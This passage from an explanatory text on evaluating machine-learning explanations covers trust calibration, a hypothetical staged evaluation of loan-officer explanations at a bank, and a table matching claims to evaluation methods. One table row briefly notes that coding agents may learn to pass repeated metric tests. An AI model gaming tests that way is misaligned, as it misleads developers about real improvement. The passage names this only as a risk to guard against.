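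Human ratings take time as well as money. A coding agent that had to wait two days for ratings after each attempt would need 200 days for 100 attempts. Loan officers and doctors also cost much more than online volunteers, and there are fewer of them, so it makes sense to use their time only on explanations that have already passed cheaper tests.

### Claims that need people

Claims about what people understand, decide or trust have to be tested with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider lay volunteers and simplified tasks appropriate for general questions, such as which format people read fastest under time pressure. A study of loan officers' decisions needs loan officers as participants, or at least people with similar training. If their time is scarce, they can do just part of the real task.

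Claims about trust need particular care, because more trust is not always better. Suppose a model is right about 80% of applications. With explanation A, loan officers follow the model in 90% of the cases where it is right and in 80% of those where it is wrong. With explanation B, they follow it in 85% and 40%. Each decision is a simple yes or no, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision:

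A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76

B: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80

The officers follow the model 88% of the time with A and 76% with B, but they make better decisions with B. A questionnaire about trust would probably favour A. The researcher has to record cases where the model was right separately from cases where it was wrong, and needs enough of both.

A new study is also needed for a new group of users, even if the explanations stay the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a doctor may prefer a larger model that includes facts she already knows, while a hospital ethicist may care only about whether the model treats patients fairly. Evidence that short lists help one of them is only weak evidence that they help the other. The participants in the counterfactual study were lay people, and Liedeker and colleagues leave open whether experts would judge the explanations the same way.

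### A staged evaluation at a bank

Automated metrics and human evaluation work best in sequence. For example, a hypothetical bank wants explanations that help its loan officers notice when the credit model is wrong. The explainer has 200 possible settings, which combine two attribution methods, five comparison datasets, five sample counts and four list lengths.

The team first writes down the claim, the metrics and the rules for dropping a setting. It then takes 1,000 past loans, for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid, and sets half aside.

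The team then runs each setting twice on the other 500 loans and drops any setting whose top reason changes in more than 5% of cases. Suppose this removes 60 settings. The team scores the remaining 140 for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using two different replacements for the deleted entries. This takes 280,000 runs of the credit model, or less than five minutes at a millisecond per run. The team compares each setting with random lists of the same length so that longer lists gain no advantage.

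The best of 140 scores will be partly due to luck, so the team scores the top ten settings again on the 500 loans it put aside and keeps the best three. If two settings give nearly the same reasons for every loan, the team keeps only one, since the officers couldn't tell them apart.

Forty loan officers then each judge whether the borrower repaid on 24 other past loans. They see six loans with each of the three explanations and six with the model's rating alone. The rating is wrong for half of the loans in each group, far more often than in practice, because the study would otherwise contain too few errors to measure. At three minutes per loan, the study takes 48 hours of the officers' time in total.

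Each group now has 120 decisions about loans that the model got wrong. With that many, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between two groups. Suppose the officers catch 42% of the model's errors without an explanation, and 44%, 58% and 40% with explanations A, B and C. Only B is clearly better than no explanation. The team made three comparisons, so one could still have come out well by chance. It therefore repeats the study with just two groups, B and the rating alone. This doubles the number of decisions in each group and reduces the gap that chance can easily produce to about 9 points. The team also checks that officers with explanation B don't reject more of the model's correct ratings.

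Without the screening, the same 960 decisions would have covered 200 settings, with fewer than five for each. Giving every setting as many decisions as the final three received would have taken 2,400 hours.

The 197 settings that the team screened out may include the most helpful one, because faithfulness scores have been poor predictors of how much explanations help people. If the bank can afford it, the team should add to the test with officers a setting that passed the consistency check but ranked low on the metrics. If officers do as well with it as with the top three, the team should use the metrics only to remove bad settings, not to rank good ones.

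The bank can then say that B helped its loan officers catch errors on past loans. It can't conclude from this that refused applicants will understand the same list of reasons in a letter, since applicants are a different group with a different purpose. After small technical changes, the bank can rely on the metrics to check that B still behaves as before.

### Matching the evaluation to the claim

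| Claim | Suitable evaluation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation names what the model relies on | Removal tests with several replacements, compared with random explanations | Unfamiliar inputs and redundant features distort the score |
| The method finds features related to the answer | Planted data with an answer key | The model may use other features, and planted cases may be unlike real ones |
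| The explanation is short, stable or quick to produce | A direct count or measurement | A useless explanation can score perfectly |
| A new method is better than older ones | A shared benchmark with fixed models and hidden test data | The leaderboard may measure a different quality from the one claimed |
| The latest version is an improvement | The same metrics after each change, with other tests held back | Developers or coding agents learn to pass the test |
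| An AI system can use the explanation | Questions for a language model, then complete tasks | The text may hide part of the model, or the reader may guess |
| People understand the model | People predict its output on new cases | Volunteers may differ from the real users |
| People trust the model when they should | How often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong | Greater trust can look like success |
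| The explanation improves decisions | Real users on real or past cases, with a group that sees no explanation | Too few participants, or a task that is too artificial |
| It also works for another group of users | A new study with that group | Earlier results may not carry over |
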